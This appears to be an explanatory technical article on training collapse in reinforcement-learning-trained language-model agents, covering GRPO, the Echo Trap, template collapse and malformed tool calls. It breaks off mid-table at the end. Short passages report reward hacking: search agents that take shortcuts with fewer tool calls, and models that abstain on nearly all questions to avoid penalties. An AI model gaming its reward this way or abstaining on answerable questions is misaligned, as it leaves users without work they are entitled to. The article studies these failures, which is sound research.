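# Training collapse in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning: repetitive reasoning, failed tool calls and refusals to answer

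## What is training collapse, and how are tool-using agents trained?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model tries a task, a program scores the result, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use this method to teach models to use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. A model that uses tools over several steps is called an agent. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained two open models to use a search engine and reported average gains of 41% and 20% over several baselines that retrieve documents without such training.

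Training collapse is a lasting loss of working behaviour during training, after a period in which the model worked or improved. The model's reasoning becomes repetitive, its tool calls start to fail, or it declines questions that it can still answer.

In an invented example, a search agent gets the question "Which city is the birthplace of the architect of the Sydney Opera House?" A working model reasons briefly that it needs the architect's name, sends a query, and reads a passage that names Jørn Utzon. It then sends a second query about Utzon, reads that he came from Copenhagen, and answers "Copenhagen".

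Now suppose that training has gone wrong. One collapsed model reads the first passage and writes that it should check the information carefully, then keeps rephrasing that sentence until it runs out of space. (*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Echo Trap" for a model's repetition of reasoning patterns that once earned reward.) Another opens a tool call and immediately ends its message, so the search engine gets no query. A third has both passages but replies "not enough information", although it names the city when the prompt forbids it to decline. Different studies document these failures, mostly in small open models, and it is not known whether one leads to the next.

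### One training step

A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' replies and the final answer. A turn is one stretch of model output between two tool replies. The model being trained is called the policy because it is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Agentic RL*, Wolfe describes training as alternating between collecting rollouts from the current policy and using them to update it.

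Search-R1 is a useful example of the first operation because many later studies of collapse build on it. The prompt tells the model to reason first and to put any search query between a pair of tags. When the closing tag appears, the system pauses the model, runs the query, inserts the results into the text between a different pair of tags, and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches its action limit. If a turn contains neither a query nor an answer, the system inserts a message that the action was incorrect and lets the model try again.

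Jin and colleagues deliberately use a crude reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on the quality of the searches. They also left formatting out of the reward because their model already kept to the required structure.

The next step turns rewards into advantages. An advantage is the number that sets how strongly the update makes a trajectory's tokens more or less likely. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically of about the same size as the policy, to predict how well an attempt is going, and it derives the advantages from those predictions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. GRPO samples a group of trajectories for the same prompt and scores each against the others:

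advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

In a group of eight trajectories where two reach the right answer, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct trajectory gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. Every token the model wrote in a trajectory receives that trajectory's advantage. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they always do, because GRPO measures each reward against the group's mean.

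If all eight trajectories fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the rewards in such a zero-variance group. *DAPO* (2025) reports that prompts with uniformly correct answers become more common as training goes on, which leaves fewer prompts in each batch with a learning signal and makes the update noisier.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to questions whose results vary little. A correct trajectory gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only correct one of the eight, but +1.00 if four are correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, but adds that without the division, the rare success on a hard question counts for less.

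The final step is the update, which raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far from its value before the update. Much of the text in a search trajectory is retrieved rather than written by the model. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved passages so that the calculation skips their tokens. Without the mask, training would push the model to make the search engine's sentences more or less likely. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* that masked passages can still do harm, because they stay in the context and affect everything the model writes next.

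### The KL penalty, entropy and control tokens

Most training recipes also penalize the policy in proportion to how far its token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the term is called the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence token by token as r − ln r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero where the two probabilities are equal, 0.19 where the policy has doubled the token's probability, and 1.61 where it has cut the probability to a quarter. A coefficient then scales the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range. In a zero-variance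 group, only the KL penalty still updates the model.

The reference model used in this penalty can change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) periodically replaced it with the latest policy to give training more room to explore. The penalty then limits how fast the policy drifts but sets no fixed limit on how far.

Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. If two tokens each have a 50% probability, the entropy is one bit; if one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.08 bits. Some decline during training is normal, because the model settles on what works. Wang and colleagues associate healthy learning with a steady fall in entropy, and they often found sudden rises or erratic swings in runs where the model's reasoning had deteriorated.

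Control tokens are special tokens that mark structure, such as the start of a tool call or the end of a message. The software around the model depends on them. In the format that Wolfe describes for the Qwen3 models, the marker that closes a tool call stops generation so that the system can read the call and run it. Such a marker can be a single entry in the vocabulary, in which case producing it depends on the probability of one token. *ParaVT* (2026) notes that the tool-call tag of Qwen3-VL, a model for images and video, is a single token, whereas an alternative tag tested in the same work breaks into several ordinary tokens.

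*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) shows how errors in these markers break tool calls in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In healthy turns, control tokens separate the reasoning, the header of the tool call and its arguments. In failing turns, a marker is missing or has run into the neighbouring text, and the software extracts a call with no arguments, or a tool name that matches no tool because markup is attached to it. In the cases shown, the model then retried with a well-formed call. Working models therefore make occasional malformed calls, which are evidence of collapse only when training makes them the norm.

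### Why many turns make training harder

In a single-turn task the model writes one response and gets one score, but an agent may write five or ten turns before it gets a score, and that one reward has to serve for all of them. This is the credit assignment problem. Suppose the agent in the Sydney example finds Utzon with its first search, finds the right passage about his origins with its second, and then answers "Denmark". Exact matching scores the answer 0. In the group of eight above, both good searches then receive −0.58, the same as the answer.

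Deng and colleagues measured how common this is. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions from a standard dataset and checked whether the first search in each wrong trajectory had retrieved the same documents as a correct trajectory. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong trajectories had begun with such a useful search, which GRPO penalized.

This is less absurd than it sounds, because the same search also appears in correct trajectories, where it receives +1.73. If all eight attempts open with an identical query, the two upward pushes and six downward pushes cancel exactly, ignoring clipping and differences in length. If the query appears in both correct trajectories but only three of the wrong ones, the net push is upward. Comparison within the group therefore does assign credit, but slowly and with a lot of noise. In a real network, however, the pushes may not cancel. According to Deng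 and colleagues' analysis, the downward pushes can outweigh the upward ones when the wrong responses are improbable and their internal representations resemble those of the right ones, and search agents often meet both conditions.

One approach is to score the steps as well as the outcome. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that rewards each reasoning step, and Wolfe finds such process rewards common in agent training. Another approach is to use PPO, whose second network estimates progress token by token. In tests with 16 trajectories per prompt and up to five turns each, Wang and colleagues found that PPO collapsed later than GRPO on a gambling task and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but GRPO was steadier on Frozen Lake, a game in which the player sometimes slips at random.

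Besides making credit hard to assign, tool use requires the model to reason from text that it did not write and would perhaps never have written. An early mistake also stays in the context of every later turn. In *Deep Research*, a survey of research agents, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe that PPO and GRPO are stable in single-turn settings but often become unstable over many turns. Researchers do not agree on why. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists numerical instability, unfamiliar rollouts and sparse rewards among the proposed causes. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) adds coarse credit assignment and outputs that shrink to a fixed template, and says that nobody had compared the effects of retrieval, reward and training data under one controlled set-up.

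### What counts as collapse

Studies differ in how severe a failure they call collapse. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) calls the collapse of search agents "catastrophic and irreversible", while Shi and colleagues include gradual declines in reward as well as abrupt ones. "Lasting" is a safer criterion than "irreversible", because few runs continue long enough to show that recovery is impossible, and Che and colleagues report one run in which a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered. The criterion also has to concern behaviour, because reward usually falls in a collapse but can also rise. If the scoring rule penalises errors but not declining to answer, average reward can climb towards zero while the model stops answering altogether.

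A plateau is milder than collapse because the model stops improving but still works. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small models on the same multi-turn tool tasks. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's performance often fell suddenly to near zero, with invalid tool calls. Qwen3-1.7B mostly improved little, with some decline over time. Only the first case is clearly collapse, while the second is between a plateau and a slow decline.

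Reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the designers wanted, looks quite different from collapse in the logs. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes search agents that made fewer and fewer tool calls under GRPO and settled on shortcuts. Their reward stayed high, but they did worse on hard questions that need careful checking. These agents still worked, though in a narrower way than intended. The two problems can overlap, since a shortcut that the reward keeps reinforcing may end as an empty routine, and a model that gets more reward by refusing every question has in a sense both hacked the reward and collapsed.

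In collapse, a model loses the ability to do the task it is training on, even though every batch still contains relevant examples. This differs from ordinary forgetting, which affects skills outside the current training. *DeepSeekMath* reports a clear example of forgetting before any reinforcement learning. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on code solved 25.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, but only 12.2% after further training on mathematics, while its mathematics improved. A model trained on a mix of code and mathematics in a single stage solved 29.3%.

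### Declining, refusing and failing to answer

A model can leave a question unanswered for several reasons, and a reader can't tell them apart from a log that records only "no correct answer". Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence, as in "I don't know" or "not enough information". It is the right response when the evidence is missing, but a symptom of collapse when the model could have answered. An observer can establish that the model could have answered only by separately checking what it knows.

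In a safety refusal, the model declines a request because it is harmful, such as a request to explain how to make a poison, even though it may know the answer. Studies of collapse in search and mathematics rarely involve such requests, so a rise in "refusals" there normally means that the model is abstaining more often. It doesn't show whether the model has become more cautious about dangerous material.

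An empty or unfinished answer contains no judgement about the question. The model may have looped until it reached the length limit, used all its allowed searches, or ended its message partway through a tool call. Shi and colleagues describe such "void turns", which contain fragmented text, repetition or a premature stop, and which spoil the turns after them.

Whether training can distinguish these cases depends on the reward. Under exact matching, an abstention, a blank and a confident error all earn 0, so the model has no incentive to prefer one over another. In the school mathematics experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a correct number earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong or unreadable answer receives a penalty. At a high penalty, both runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every problem the model had solved in all eight attempts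 before training. Because unreadable output counted as an error, these abstentions did not include answers with broken formatting. Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, also needs careful interpretation because it falls both when a model abstains and when its answers get cut off. A longer length limit may fix the cut-off answers but will not reduce abstention.

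## How does reasoning turn into filler, repetition and templates?

A model's reasoning can degrade in three ways during training, and researchers tend to call all of them collapse. The text can become repetitive or meaningless, shrink to a few stock lines that the model writes every time, or stay fluent and varied in wording but lose its connection to the question. In the third case, a search agent might begin every task with some version of "I should identify the key entity and verify it", whether the question is about an architect's birthplace or the age of a bridge. These patterns look different in the training logs and probably have different causes.

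### Repetition and nonsense in Kevin-32B

Researchers at Stanford and the AI company Cognition built Kevin-32B to write fast programs for graphics processors (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, *Kevin-32B*, 2025). They started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and trained it with GRPO on 180 tasks. In each task, the model rewrites a standard deep-learning operation as a CUDA kernel, a small program that runs directly on the graphics processor. The system compiles and times the kernel and returns the error message or the speed, and the model tries again, for four turns in all. A correct kernel earns a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup over the reference version. Like a search agent, Kevin has to reason over several turns from text it did not write, although it doesn't choose when to call a tool.

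In several of Baronio and colleagues' training runs, QwQ-32B began to produce repetitive or nonsensical responses, which they called "junk", at around steps 35–40. The model always opens its reasoning with "Okay,", but as training went on the openings became erratic, for example "Okay Amigos, so I need to optimize this 3D tensor-matrix multiplication". The share of responses without the usual opening, which the team named the "Not Okay Ratio", rose well before the junk appeared.

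Their two accounts differ on the exact timing. *Kevin*, a later paper on the same model (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), plots a run in which the ratio started to rise around step 48 and junk followed 15 steps later. The junk appeared first in the final turn of each trajectory and gradually spread to earlier turns, after which the model collapsed.

The ratio probably works because the reward did not depend on the opening word, so a change in that word suggests that the updates were altering habits unrelated to the task. The ratio also takes very little computation, but it only suits a model that had a habitual opening word before training.

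The team first tried the standard remedy, a KL penalty, which their normal recipe did not include. They set its coefficient to 0.001 and then 0.01. Both settings slowed learning, and neither prevented the junk. Both values are in the lower part of the typical range, so a stronger penalty might have done more, though it would presumably have slowed learning further.

Two other changes, used together, delayed the junk until step 100:

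- **Constant length normalization.** Standard GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by the length of that response. A token in a 16,000-token response therefore counts a quarter as much as a token in a 4,000-token one with the same advantage. Dividing by a constant instead gives every token equal weight. This change significantly lowered the gradient norm, which measures how large a change to the weights the training signal calls for.
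- **Aggressive gradient clipping.** The system scaled down any gradient whose norm exceeded 0.05. The team's single-turn training had used a limit of 0.5.

This suggests that oversized updates contributed to the problem, but the two changes only delayed it, and the result doesn't show which mattered more. Noisy advantages seem a less likely cause. Raising the number of trajectories per task from 16 to 64 should have made the advantages more reliable, but junk began slightly earlier, at around step 30. Baronio and colleagues offer only a loose explanation, that the model had strayed into "a region of instability". They add that QwQ-32B had already gone through heavy training of this kind, which may have made it easier to destabilize.

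The final Kevin model comes from a 40-step training run. It found a correct kernel for 82% of 100 tasks outside the training set, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B, when each model had 16 trajectories of eight turns. The useful learning and the first junk output therefore occurred quite close together in training.

### How repetition can reinforce itself

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) suggests a way for bad text to persist once it appears. It studies agents whose entropy rises sharply during training and later falls. During these spikes, the model samples more bad text. In sets of 1,024 trajectories from successive checkpoints, duplicated sentences and format errors both increased along with entropy.

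Some of these degenerate trajectories still reach the correct answer and earn a positive advantage. GRPO applies that advantage to every token, including the duplicated sentences, so the model learns some of the junk. The damage can remain after entropy returns to normal. In severe cases, the text becomes meaningless and training breaks down completely. The same process could explain why Kevin's junk spread from turn to turn, but that is a guess.

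Degenerate output can be short. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a coding run in which entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, while responses shrank to about four tokens on a task that called for edits of several lines. It attributes the collapse to a combination of pass-or-fail rewards, a low success rate and a clipping rule that limits increases and decreases equally. A monitor that looks for high entropy or repeated sentences would miss this failure.

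*MiroMind-M1* (2025) provides some evidence that repetition contributes to instability as well as resulting from it. Its training method for mathematics penalizes repeated text more heavily the earlier the repetition starts. With the penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on two mathematics contests were steadier during training. The model answered in a single turn and used no tools, so the result may not carry over to agents.

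### Do models loop because of reinforcement learning?

Reasoning models also get stuck in loops after training, and most recent work on looping studies this problem rather than decline during training. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models and found that looping is common at low temperature, a setting that makes a model favor its most likely tokens. Larger models looped less. Distilled models, which learn by imitating the output of a stronger "teacher" model, looped a lot even when their teachers rarely did.

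Pipis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned imperfectly, and used an artificial graph task to show how imperfect learning can produce loops. If the step that makes progress is hard to learn and an easy step leads back to an earlier point, the model gives the easy step too much probability and loops. Even without this difficulty, the Transformer architecture behind these models tends to repeat the same errors over time. Training is therefore part of the cause, but this argument is about what a model failed to learn, and does not explain why a working model would start to loop after 40 steps of reinforcement learning.

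*Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that both open and closed models got stuck repeating numbers or whole statements, generally after their reasoning had reached an impasse. The reasoning began to repeat in meaning before it repeated in wording. If the same holds during training, a count of duplicated sentences will detect the problem late.

Reinforcement learning reduced looping in one set of tests. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls looping a common failure of models trained with automatically checked rewards. But in its tests, on 960 attempts at problems from a mathematics contest, Qwen3-8B looped in 56.8% of responses before training and 48.1% after training with rewards from a grading rubric. A version trained with a rubric that scored individual steps looped in 26.5%.

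The kind of looping did change. A response counted as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, repeated its step headings, or duplicated more than a tenth of its paragraphs. Before the rubric training, the model averaged 0.9 self-correction phrases per response, so its loops must have been mostly repeated headings and paragraphs. Afterwards it averaged 25.4. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to check its work, and in some responses it never stopped checking.

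### Stock reasoning and the Echo Trap

The damage from the Echo Trap is less obvious because each sentence still makes sense. Wang and colleagues identified it in the RAGEN experiments, which used four tasks. One was Sokoban, where boxes cannot be pulled back, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Another was Frozen Lake, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. A third was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description.

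The remaining task, Bandit, is the simplest and shows the trap most clearly. The model chooses between two slot-machine arms, Dragon and Phoenix, with only their names to guide it. Phoenix always pays 0.15. Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so it is the better choice, with an average of 0.25.

Before training, the model gave varied reasons. In one response it associated Dragon with patience and strength and Phoenix with speed and creativity, while in another it concluded that Phoenix would probably give a higher reward. By step 150 the responses were nearly identical, along the lines of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon." One mentioned having analysed both arms but contained no analysis.

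These late responses pick the right arm. Because the same answer is always best in this task, the model can earn reward with a stock line and without explaining its choice. The average length of its reasoning fell from 66 tokens to about 18 over 200 steps. When the researchers swapped the payoffs so that the arms' names became misleading, its reasoning still averaged about 31 tokens.

GRPO makes this worse because it reinforces bad reasoning whenever the trajectory succeeds. In one Sokoban trajectory, the model wrote that it needed to "push the target", which makes no sense in a game about pushing boxes, but it still solved the puzzle and received the reward. In another test, Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from runs using StarPO-S, a stabilized version of their method. Success on Bandit fell from 100% to 81%. On Sokoban, success was 20.7% without reasoning and 21.5% with it, a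 difference so small that the reward does little to keep the reasoning from degrading.

Repetition reinforces itself because the model trains on its own output. A phrase that often accompanies success becomes more likely, appears in more of the next batch, and gets reinforced again. Eventually the trajectories in a group are so alike that they earn nearly the same reward, and the model can learn little from comparing them. Wang and colleagues liken this to the loss of diversity in models that train repeatedly on machine-generated text.

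RAGEN identifies three signs of the Echo Trap: falling reward variation within groups, falling entropy and spikes in the gradient norm. The reward figures below come from PPO runs.

| Task | Fall in reward variation | What happened to average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | step 40 | collapsed at step 90 | step 90 |
| Bandit | lowest around step 70 | peaked at step 120 | step 170 |
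| Sokoban | around step 10 | collapsed around step 10 | step 110 |

A drop in reward variation was an early warning of collapse on Frozen Lake and Bandit but not on Sokoban. Variation also falls when a model gets good at a task, so a drop does not always mean collapse. On Frozen Lake, performance was close to its best when the variation dropped. The gradient spikes came late, and Wang and colleagues think a model is unlikely to recover after them.

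Entropy is harder to interpret. The researchers list a drop in entropy as a sign of the trap, but they also associate collapsed reasoning with rapid rises and erratic swings, as in the GRPO runs on Bandit and Sokoban. Both could happen in one run if entropy falls as the model repeats the stock phrase more often, then jumps when the updates become unstable. The published results don't establish that order.

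PPO collapsed later on Bandit and Sokoban, which fits the view that bad updates play a part. Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to its second network, which gives smoother estimates of progress than a comparison of final rewards. On Frozen Lake, random slips make progress hard to predict, and errors in that network may have destabilized PPO instead. Training on WebShop did not collapse under either algorithm. WebShop was the most realistic of the four tasks, and the model, larger than the one used for the games, did well on it from the start. The WebShop runs also lasted only 100 steps, half the maximum for the games.

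The Echo Trap occurs even in Bandit, a single-turn task, although it is usually presented as a problem of multi-turn training. Reasoning also narrows in ordinary problem-solving. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B produced fewer distinct correct solutions after reinforcement learning in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the model could solve 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards. Stock reasoning is therefore a common by-product of reinforcement learning, but a model with only one way of solving a problem can still solve it, so this amounts to collapse only if the model stops doing the task.

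### Template collapse: fluent text that ignores the input

The follow-up study, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), describes a failure called template collapse, which entropy does not reveal. The model's attempts at one prompt still differ in wording, so entropy stays high, but its reasoning for one prompt would fit any other just as well. The plain-language summary of *RAGEN-2* compares this to a student who memorizes one essay structure and uses it for every question.

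The researchers tracked it with a mutual-information measure, which scores how well reasoning can be matched to the prompt that produced it. In training without their remedy, this score fell well before the success rate did. Reasoning also grew shorter in all eight environments where they measured its length.

Their explanation treats each update as a mixture of signal and noise:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and they all earn similar rewards. The advantages are then close to zero.
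2. The task gradient, the part of the update that comes from the rewards, is therefore weak. Its maximum size is proportional to the square root of the reward variance, so a hundredfold drop in variance lowers the ceiling tenfold.
3. The update also contains regularization, which does not depend on reward. Here that means the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, a small incentive to keep the next-token probabilities spread out. Regularization stays about as strong as before and now makes up most of the update.
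4. Regularization doesn't favour reasoning that suits this prompt over reasoning that would suit any prompt. Over many such updates the differences between prompts fade, while the entropy bonus keeps the wording varied.

To test this, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The task gradient grew with the variance, while the regularization gradient stayed flat, as the explanation predicts. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban four times, each time on a different quarter of the prompts, ranked by reward variance. Success was 21.1% with the highest-variance quarter, then 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% as variance decreased. The mutual-information score fell with each lower-variance quarter, from 0.95 to 0.73.

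This is good evidence that the model learns more from prompts with varied rewards. It is weaker evidence about regularization, because a model that trains only on prompts with nearly equal rewards has little to learn from, with or without regularization. A more direct test would be to remove the regularization and check whether templates still form.

There are other reasons to doubt that regularization is the main cause. The KL penalty pulls the model towards a reference model whose reasoning depends on the prompt, so it should help to preserve that dependence. Some of the study's own plots suggest this too. Runs with KL or entropy regularization as the intervention kept their mutual-information scores, while the run without filtering lost its score. Kevin's junk output appeared with the KL coefficient at zero, so at least that failure needs another explanation.

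GRPO complicates the second step too, because the square-root limit assumes that an advantage is the reward minus the mean, whereas GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. If half the trajectories earn 0.50 and half earn 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if they had earned 0 and 1. A trivial difference in reward can then produce a strong update in an arbitrary direction. Wang and colleagues report substantial task gradients with almost no useful signal when the reward variance is near zero. The noise that degrades the reasoning may therefore come from the rewards as much as from regularization.

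### Filtering for informative prompts

The remedy in RAGEN-2 is a filter that does not depend on which source of noise matters more. After the model has made its attempts, the filter ranks the prompts in the batch by reward variance. Starting with the highest, it keeps prompts until they account for at least 90% of the batch's total variance, and it leaves the rest out of the update. Suppose eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 4, 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 18. Since 90% of 18 is 16.2, the filter keeps the first four, which add up to 17. In one Sokoban experiment, it kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of eight.

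The table gives the peak success rate, in per cent, first without the filter and then with it. MetaMathQA consists of mathematics questions, and in Countdown the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. Dr. GRPO is the GRPO variant that Kevin's length normalization came from.

| Algorithm and model | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
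| PPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |

The filter usually helped, most clearly on Sokoban, but there was almost no room for improvement on Countdown. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which also accepts images, gained the most. Its success rate on Frozen Lake rose from 16.0% to 69.5% with text input and from 19.5% to 79.0% with images.

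The size of the benefit is less certain than the table suggests. For Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, the gain ranged from about 3 to about 20 percentage points across experiments in the same study. These gains are also in peak scores, which a model can reach before it collapses. But in a separate Sokoban comparison, the unfiltered run collapsed, with success falling below 1% at some point, and the run with the 90% filter did not.

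The filter works when rewards vary much more on some prompts than on others. In one GRPO experiment on Frozen Lake, reward variance was similar across prompts, so the filter discarded prompts more or less at random and success fell by 5 points. The filter also needs reward differences to reflect how well the agent played. In tests that made Frozen Lake more random, the filter kept its advantage at up to 50% randomness but lost it at 80–100%, where rewards depend mostly on luck.

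A model's results can improve while its reasoning gets worse. In an alternative version, the researchers kept every prompt but only half of the trajectories, those with the highest and lowest rewards. Success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20, meaning that the model's written reasoning had less to do with the puzzle it was solving. The reasoning therefore can't have been guiding all of its moves.

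Template collapse can also leave the output's format intact. Some runs had almost perfectly valid formatting but very low mutual-information scores. An agent in this state could keep sending well-formed tool calls long after its reasoning had stopped depending on the question.

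## Why do tool calls start to fail or disappear?

A model can write a tool call that the software can't read, write a readable call that fails when it runs, or stop calling the tool. For example, a mathematics agent that can run Python code might leave out the marker that closes the call, so no code runs. It might write a complete call containing buggy code, so the interpreter returns an error. Or it might answer directly, without calling the tool. These behaviors have different causes, and the last isn't always a failure, because accuracy can rise while the calls disappear.

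### Malformed calls

Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on 300 questions from BFCL-V3, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, and tracked how the format of the models' tool calls broke down. In one example, the user asks the agent to check the price of a flight, book it and fetch the invoice. In 100 of the questions a required tool is missing, and in another 100 the user leaves out a necessary detail, so the agent sometimes has to ask a question instead of calling a tool. The reward is 1 if the agent made the right calls and left the simulated systems in the right state, and 0 otherwise, so the agent can lose the whole reward through one mistake in an interaction of up to 30 turns.

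The researchers sorted the models' outputs into four states:

- **Healthy tool call:** the opening and closing markers match, and the text between them names a tool and its arguments in the required format.
- **Healthy response:** the model replies in ordinary language, with no tool-call markup, and ends its message properly.
- **Polluted text:** pieces of markup turn up in the wrong place, such as an end-of-message marker inside a call or an opening marker in the middle of a reply.
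- **Collapsed:** the output is only an end-of-message marker, or a tool-call marker with an end-of-message marker directly after it.

Early in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct kept tool calls separate from ordinary replies. Then fragments of markup began to appear in the replies. By the later stages, the model assigned most of the probability to the bare opening marker followed by the end marker, which gives the software no tool name or arguments. Hao and colleagues call this structural collapse. The reward dropped suddenly at the same time, and the KL divergence from the reference model jumped and stayed high.

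Qwen3-1.7B solved 12.5% of the test questions before training but only 1.5% at its final checkpoint. It ended much closer to collapse than its training curve indicated, since the curve showed only a small gain followed by a slight decline.

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning over-amplifies a few control tokens when nothing in the training protects the structure of a tool call. This leaves open why those tokens were amplified. They suggest that an empty message may raise reward or avoid penalties, but under their scoring rule it normally earns 0, the same as any other failed attempt.

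Three details of the set-up may help explain the drift, though the experiments did not isolate any of them. First, before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved only about 3% of questions of the kinds it trained on. If every question were equally hard, roughly three in four groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and in those groups the reward would give no information about what a good call looks like. Second, the KL coefficient was 0.0001, a tenth of the lower end of the typical range, so the KL penalty did little to keep the control tokens near their original probabilities. Third, some of the questions call for a turn without a tool call, which may have made the model more likely to end its message early.

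### Adding correct examples

If the model has not reliably learned how tool calls are structured, training it on well-formed calls should help. Hao and colleagues tested several ways to do this. The table gives the percentage of test questions that the final checkpoint solved, averaged over four categories. One category, with very long contexts, was not used in training.

| Training | What it adds | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
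|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GRPO alone | – | 0 | 1.5 |
| Imitation alone | The model copies correct BFCL trajectories | 16.75 | 20 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | The same, before reinforcement learning | 17.25 | 0 |
| Reference solution in the group | One of eight trajectories is a correct solution | 1.5 | 0 |
| Hints | Two of eight attempts see a hint, which the system removes before the update | 0 | 0.75 |
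| Alternating correction | Between rounds of GRPO, the model copies solutions to questions on which every attempt failed | 20 | 23.25 |
| Alternating correction with reflections | The same, plus written analyses of the model's attempts | 25.75 | 19.5 |

(For Qwen2.5 after imitation alone, the four category scores printed in the study do not average to 16.75. Adding the printed gains to the untrained model's scores does give that average.)

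Of the methods that used reinforcement learning, only the alternating ones ended well above the untrained score on both models. Putting outside help into the GRPO update helped little or not at all. Those updates trained the model on text it would have been unlikely to write unaided, and the KL divergence rose well above its level in ordinary GRPO. A separate imitation phase can also use its own learning rate, whereas a mixed update has to use one rate for both. In tests on Qwen2.5, imitation worked better at ten times the reinforcement learning rate.

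The contribution of reinforcement learning to these results is less clear. On Qwen3-1.7B, imitation alone scored 20%, close to the scores of both alternating methods. The best result for Qwen2.5 also depended on reflections written by a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, so part of that gain may have come from learning from them.

Imitation training before GRPO rescued Qwen2.5 but not Qwen3, which the researchers attribute to a formatting mismatch of a few tokens. Qwen3 normally writes its reasoning in a marked block before it acts. To switch this off, the researchers put an empty reasoning block before each action during reinforcement learning, but their imitation examples had no such block. Comparison runs with and without the block support this explanation.

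The supervised methods also made the models more dependent on the format they were trained on. Hao and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5 versions on ACEBench, a second benchmark with unfamiliar tools. When the calls used Qwen's usual format, the untrained model scored 31.6%, compared with 24.1% for imitation alone, 21.6% for alternating correction and 25.8% for the version with reflections. When the calls had to follow ACEBench's own format, the untrained model scored 26%, and the same three versions scored 0%, 8.75% and 12%, respectively. But the model that had collapsed under GRPO alone still worked in the unfamiliar format, which suggests that it kept some of its ability.

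### Well-formed calls that fail when they run

Calls can keep a valid format and still get worse. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports a run in which Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to solve competition mathematics with a Python interpreter. Its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 39.0% at step 200 and fell to 26.6% by step 500. The reference model without tools scored 35%. The model did not lose interest in its tool:

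| | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
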